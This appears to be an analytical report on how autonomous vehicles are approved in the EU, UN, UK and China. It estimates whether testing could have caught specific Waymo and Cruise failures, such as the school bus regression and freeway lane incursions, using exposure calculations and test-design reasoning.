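EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires official approval of a fully automated vehicle's driving system. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety management and evidence, and they can run their own tests. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) explains that the regulation defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, uses human driving as the baseline and ties the criteria to the operational design domain. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing through driving alone that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 600 million miles at 20 miles per hour. Member states also control where the vehicles may operate.

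On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to different UN agreements. The text for the group that includes the United States and China calls for virtual, track and road tests, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). That text takes effect in a country only through the country's own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

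UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must also have their safety management audited and show that their simulators are credible. The simulator requirement matters because so much of the evidence now comes from simulation. The drafts relied more on these processes than on tests with a fixed pass mark. That makes sense because developers can train a system to pass a fixed test, but it also makes the result depend heavily on how thoroughly the auditors check.

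The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before the government authorises it. The safety principles under the Act must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than that of the average driver. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot passenger services earlier under a separate permit scheme. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority.

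**China.** Cities issue most permits under national guidelines. Companies must pass closed-course tests before they drive on public roads, and cities usually let them remove the safety operator in stages, first from the driver's seat and then from the car. National rules from 2021 require at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres (about 620 miles) of supervised testing in the area concerned before a company may begin trial passenger services. Over that distance, a failure that happens on average once every 1,000 miles would have a better than even chance of not occurring during the test. Transport ministry guidelines from 2023 allow fully driverless taxis with remote operators if the city agrees and each operator supervises no more than three cars.

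## Judging which failures testing could have predicted

Approval rules mostly set how far a company must drive and which documents it must file, but seldom name the situations it has to test. So when a robotaxi fails in public, someone has to judge whether a sensible test would have exposed the fault.

### Four questions and three verdicts

For any failure, ask:

1. Had a law, a driving manual or an earlier incident already named the situation?
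2. Could a test have represented it, on a track, in simulation or by replaying recorded drives?
3. Was there a pass criterion that the behaviour would have failed?
4. Would ordinary testing have met the situation often enough to show the failure?

Judgments about whether testing could have predicted a failure should rest on what people knew before it happened. A recall report is good evidence of what went wrong, but it can't show that testers should have known to look for it.

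The answers lead to one of three verdicts:

- **Testable in advance.** The situation had a name, a test could represent it, and the behaviour would have failed a known criterion. A failure also belongs here if ordinary testing would have run into it anyway.
- **Discoverable only by deliberate search.** Nobody had named the situation, but someone who systematically varied familiar scenes could have produced it, and the result would plainly have been a failure.
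- **Unlikely to be found before deployment.** No test could represent the situation, no criterion ruled out the behaviour, or the failure was so rare, even in close copies of the situation, that a search would probably have missed it.

A company can stage any situation named in the law, even one its cars rarely encounter on the road, so rarity alone doesn't excuse a failure.

Each verdict below is rated high, medium or low confidence. The earlier grades, which describe what a record supports, don't fit here because outsiders can't see which tests the faulty software passed.

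### The school bus regression in numbers

Testing could very likely have caught the problem with the update that made Waymo's cars set off before a school bus had finished loading. The NTSB notes that Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus that is showing its signals, so a test could fail any car that sets off while the stop arm is out.

Ordinary road testing would probably have missed the fault. Austin ISD counted 1.5 violations a week, and Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 200 cars. Ten test cars driving the same roads at the same hours would have had one-twentieth of the exposure, so they would have averaged 1.5 ÷ 20 = 0.075 violations a week, or one in about 13 weeks. The chance of at least one in *t* weeks is 1 − exp(−0.075*t*), which reaches 95% at about 40 weeks, longer than a school year of about 36 weeks.

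One-twentieth is a generous assumption. According to the California State Assembly, all the companies testing in the state logged a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Of those, 4.2 million were driverless, which leaves about 5 million with a test driver. Waymo's system alone was driving about 2 million miles a week, or 104 million a year.

The timing of the release also made the failure harder to catch in testing. Austin counted 19 violations at a rate of 1.5 a week, so its count covered about 13 weeks, which puts the start of its school year within days of the August 20 release. Much of the road testing of that release probably took place during the summer holidays, when few school buses were running. Most of the fleet had the software about four weeks after the release. In those four weeks, the ten test cars together would have had only a 26% chance of committing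 at least one violation.

Testers can stage a stop for a bus instead of waiting for one to appear in traffic. If the car set off early at one staged stop in ten, 29 stops would give a 95% chance of seeing it happen. At ten minutes a stop, that would take about five hours. If it set off early at one in a hundred, the same chance would require 299 stops and about 50 hours, still only a week or so of work.

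But the test has to reproduce the trigger, which was that the car's software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. If the car waits well clear of a bus in an empty car park, that might never happen, and even a thousand stops would not reveal the failure. Testers would have to put the car close to the bus's path, or bring an ambulance or a city bus up behind it.

Replaying recorded drives avoids this problem, because real traffic supplies the trigger. Replay usually becomes unreliable once the new software acts differently from the old, but here the failure is the decision to set off, which comes before the two diverge. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025. Vehicles running the faulty release received a little under one citation per million miles. If the older drives contained similar encounters at the same rate, replaying all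 of them would have produced about 85 early departures. Waymo presumably hasn't kept every recording, and some of those miles were driven in the summer. Still, replaying a random 5% of the miles would have had almost a 99% chance of producing at least one early departure.

Waymo's account also suggests that a test could detect the fault. The company rolled out the November hotfix "following successful validation", according to the recall report published by NHTSA. Unless that validation skipped the defect the hotfix was meant to fix, Waymo by then had a test that could tell the faulty software from the corrected version. But its engineers had real failures to work from, which testers in August did not.

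The violations counted in Austin may have had several causes. Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation doesn't match many of the videos, in which the car never visibly stopped or slowed. If only half of the violations came from the August release, the ten test cars would commit one from that cause every 27 weeks on average, and finding this particular fault with 95% probability would take 80 weeks. But a test driver who saw the car start to pass a stop arm should report it whatever the cause, so the full rate of 1.5 violations a week is a fairer basis for judging whether road testing would have given a warning.

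### Verdicts on the other failures

| Failure | Named beforehand? | Could a test represent it? | Clear criterion? | Would ordinary testing meet it? | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus regression | Yes, in law | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Testable in advance | High |
| Freeway closures | Yes, in road-work manuals | Yes | Yes | Probably | Testable in advance | Medium for spring, high for autumn |
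| Floodwater | Yes, in safety advice | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Testable in advance | High |
| Gates and chains | Yes, in earlier collisions | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Testable in advance | Medium |
| Towed pickup | No | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Deliberate search | Medium |
| Articulated bus | Only in part | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely to be found | Low |
| Cruise dragging | Only in part | Yes | In part | No | Deliberate search | Medium |

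**Freeway closures.** American road crews follow a federal manual with dozens of standard layouts for signs and cones, so Waymo's testers had a ready-made list of situations to test before its cars drove into closed lanes. Its cars had also driven on Californian freeways for years before carrying the public there, and must have met plenty of roadworks. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that experts wonder why the roads that should have been easiest now look hardest. Part of the reason may be that freeways are easy on average. They have no crossing traffic and hardly any pedestrians, so a good overall score there reveals little about how the cars handle a coned-off lane at night.

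Confidence in the verdict is only medium for the spring events because their trigger is uncertain. One of the two explanations in the June recall report is that the cars prioritized avoiding other hazards. If that was the cause, a test with cones on an otherwise empty road could have missed it. By the autumn, Waymo had 13 of its own incursions to build tests from.

Testing could probably have predicted the floodwater failure. Official advice to drivers is to turn around at flooded roads, and in February 2026, two months before a flood carried one of its cars into a creek, Waymo demonstrated a simulator that could generate a flooded cul-de-sac. Testers didn't need realistic water, because the car had detected the flood and driven on. They could have marked the lane ahead as possibly impassable in simulation and checked whether the planner stopped the car. They would have had to try several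 speeds, since the defect applied only to roads faster than a cul-de-sac, but speed is among the first things a tester would vary.

**Gates and chains.** Hanging a chain across a driveway to see whether a car hits it is one of the cheapest track tests. Waymo's cars had 16 such collisions in roughly 57 million driverless miles, or about one every 3.5 million miles, so a test fleet would have needed to drive more than 10 million miles for a 95% chance of one. After the earliest of the 16, the rest were foreseeable. Confidence that testing could have predicted these collisions is medium because the records don't show which step failed, so it's unclear what kind of barrier or approach a test would have needed. The wooden pole crash is different because it needed four conditions at once, and only a deliberate search was likely to combine them.

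No driving manual describes a pickup being towed backwards at an angle with its front wheels turned, but a tester wouldn't have to think of tow trucks to test for this failure. A program could turn an ordinary simulated vehicle away from its direction of travel, five degrees at a time, and check whether the forecast still followed its actual path. If the pickup was about 20 degrees off line, the program would have reached that angle on the fourth step. This assumes that Waymo's software relied too much on which way a vehicle faces, which is an inference, so confidence is medium.

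Testing probably would not have predicted the Cruise car's collision with an articulated bus. Long buses pull out of stops in San Francisco all day, but the car hit this one only because the front section was hidden while the bus braked. Even after the crash, when Cruise knew what to look for, it simulated very similar conditions and found collisions extremely unlikely. If one close copy of the scene in 1,000 ended in a collision, Cruise would have to run about 3,000 copies for a 95% chance of seeing one, and it had little reason to run that many before the crash. Confidence in this verdict is low because a search that scored forecast errors instead of collisions would have had much better odds of finding the problem, since a forecast can be badly wrong many times for each crash.

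In the Cruise dragging, another car threw a woman into the robotaxi's path, and the robotaxi then wrongly located her at its side. No test could have been expected to script that whole sequence, but engineers could have found the dangerous response without it. They could have simulated a collision with a dummy in front of the car and given the collision software the wrong impact location. The car would have pulled over with the dummy underneath. The law already required drivers to stop after hitting someone, but this was a less clear criterion for judging the test than it sounds, because moving to the edge of the road is sensible after many minor collisions. It is unknown whether Cruise ever tested what would happen if the location was wrong.

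### The problem of hindsight

After a failure, the right test looks obvious because the failure shows what to test. In early August 2025, any reasonable test plan would have included "stopped school bus" among thousands of entries, but probably not "stopped school bus, and the car's software determines that it is in the way". Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former safety adviser to NHTSA, argued in a 2023 *IEEE Spectrum* essay that it is hard to predict how AI will fail. She meant this as a warning about the technology, but a company could also cite it in its own defence.

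Relying only on what people knew beforehand removes some of this bias, but building the list of tests from a source unrelated to robotaxi failures is a better safeguard. Someone who listed every situation in a state driving handbook where a driver must stop or stay out would have a few dozen entries. These would include school buses, closed roads and police officers directing traffic, but not tow trucks pulling pickups backwards. Waymo filed recalls over stopped school buses in December 2025, freeway construction zones in June 2026 and officers' hand signals in November 2026.

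This doesn't fully answer the objection. A tester using only the handbook would know to test school buses, but not to test whether the car would wrongly detect that it was blocking someone. That tester might have staged 50 simple stops and passed the August software.

### The endless list

Even a short list of situations has endless variations. In the Atlanta case, the car came out of a side street and drove around the front of a school bus. The Autopian, working from stills of the video, could only guess how the car ended up across the middle of the road. A tester might not have thought of that route either. Koopman thinks companies should test much more, but he has also stressed that "edge cases are never going away", according to avsafety in *Weekly News*.

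Many faults need only two conditions to coincide, so software testers often cover every pair of settings instead of every combination. If testers took 30 situations from the handbook and varied six features of each, such as the light, the car's speed and the traffic behind it, with ten settings per feature, trying every combination would take 30 million runs. But each run covers 15 pairs, so fewer than 200 well-chosen runs can cover all 1,500 pairs in one situation. All 30 situations would take under 6,000 runs, less than half the number of scenarios in the library Waymo was using in 2022.

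The flood failure combined deep water with a fast road, and the school bus failure combined an extended stop arm with a vehicle that seemed to be held up. Testing every pair of listed features could easily miss the wooden pole failure, which involved four conditions, and it only works if someone has listed the right features. Traffic behind the car is an easy feature to think of, but the car's confidence that it is in the way is not.

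### When a staged bus lacks the trigger

The hardest objection to answer is that a staged bus may lack the interaction behind the fault, and some evidence supports it. Waymo described its December 2025 session with real school buses in Austin as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Such a session can show whether a car recognises the signals, but probably not what it does when it also infers that an ambulance needs to get by. The NTSB reported that Waymo cars passed more school buses in Austin the following January, including one on a special-needs route on January 14.

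Whether testing could have predicted the school bus regression depends more on what replay could have shown than on what staged tests could have, and also on the kind of change Waymo had made. Waymo knew which features used the predictions that the August release had altered. Retesting each of them, including the one that made cars clear the way for priority vehicles, would have pointed towards the fault even if nobody had imagined it beforehand. The public record doesn't show whether Waymo did some version of this retesting and missed the fault, or didn't do it.

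### What the companies, regulators and critics have said

Waymo has mostly described its failures as things to improve, which leaves open whether it should have foreseen them. It called freeway construction zones "an area of improvement", according to EVwire. A few days before Waymo filed the school bus recall, Peña told NPR that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (reported by Brady). In November 2026 the company called its latest freeway failures "largely isolated incidents" (quoted by Potter). That description is hard to accept after 24 reported incursions into closed lanes since April, even if some of them involved the same closure.

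Regulators have come closer to calling failures foreseeable. NHTSA wrote that Waymo's cars had hit objects a competent driver would be expected to avoid, which is in effect a pass criterion. California's DMV has now set one for freeways. According to Potter, it wants proof that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter gives no figure for "reliably". If it meant entering fewer than 1% of closed lanes, Waymo would need about 300 independent encounters with closed lanes, without entering any, to show this with 95% confidence.

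Koopman goes furthest in treating these failures as predictable. He writes that experienced safety engineers had always expected a software change to break something the cars could already do. He had also predicted that end-to-end learning would do well in ordinary driving but be hard to manage in rare cases. He points out that a stop sign on a school bus means something quite different from one on a post, and he recommends that, early in design, companies put special effort into testing how their cars handle school buses (Koopman).

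Koopman was right about the kind of failure, but that doesn't mean he predicted this one. Waymo hasn't said that a move to end-to-end learning caused the regression, and a changed prediction method is also consistent with several other explanations. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, in June 2026, Koopman asked why anyone should expect the next quick fix to work after three had failed, and doubted that a company could track every hazard in real time. His point about fixes has held up better, because the lane incursions resumed in October.

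Koopman and Waymo also disagree about the standard a robotaxi should meet. Waymo's Peña has said he is confident that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman wants a robotaxi to match a careful and competent driver in each situation, and his rough figures suggest that Waymo's cars didn't match even ordinary drivers. Austin had recorded 24 school bus violations by about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers.

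That comparison overstates the gap, because robotaxis drive much more than private cars. NHTSA's figures of 2 million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles imply 1,000 miles a week per car, roughly four times what a private car covers. Per mile, the gap shrinks from twelvefold to about threefold. That is still a poor result for Waymo, although the human figure is very rough and most of the violations came before any improvement since March. The choice of benchmark matters for testing because a release in which some cars ignore the stop arm could pass if it only had to beat the average driver, but would fail if it had to obey the law.

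Koopman has proposed a federal standard with tests for school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. He accepts that passing wouldn't prove a car safe, but argues that the standard would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road and give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall. The August 2025 software might well have passed a basic school bus test by stopping and waiting beside a bus with no other traffic around. To catch that fault, the test would need to include traffic that the software might classify as blocked by the car, and Waymo would have to repeat it for every release.
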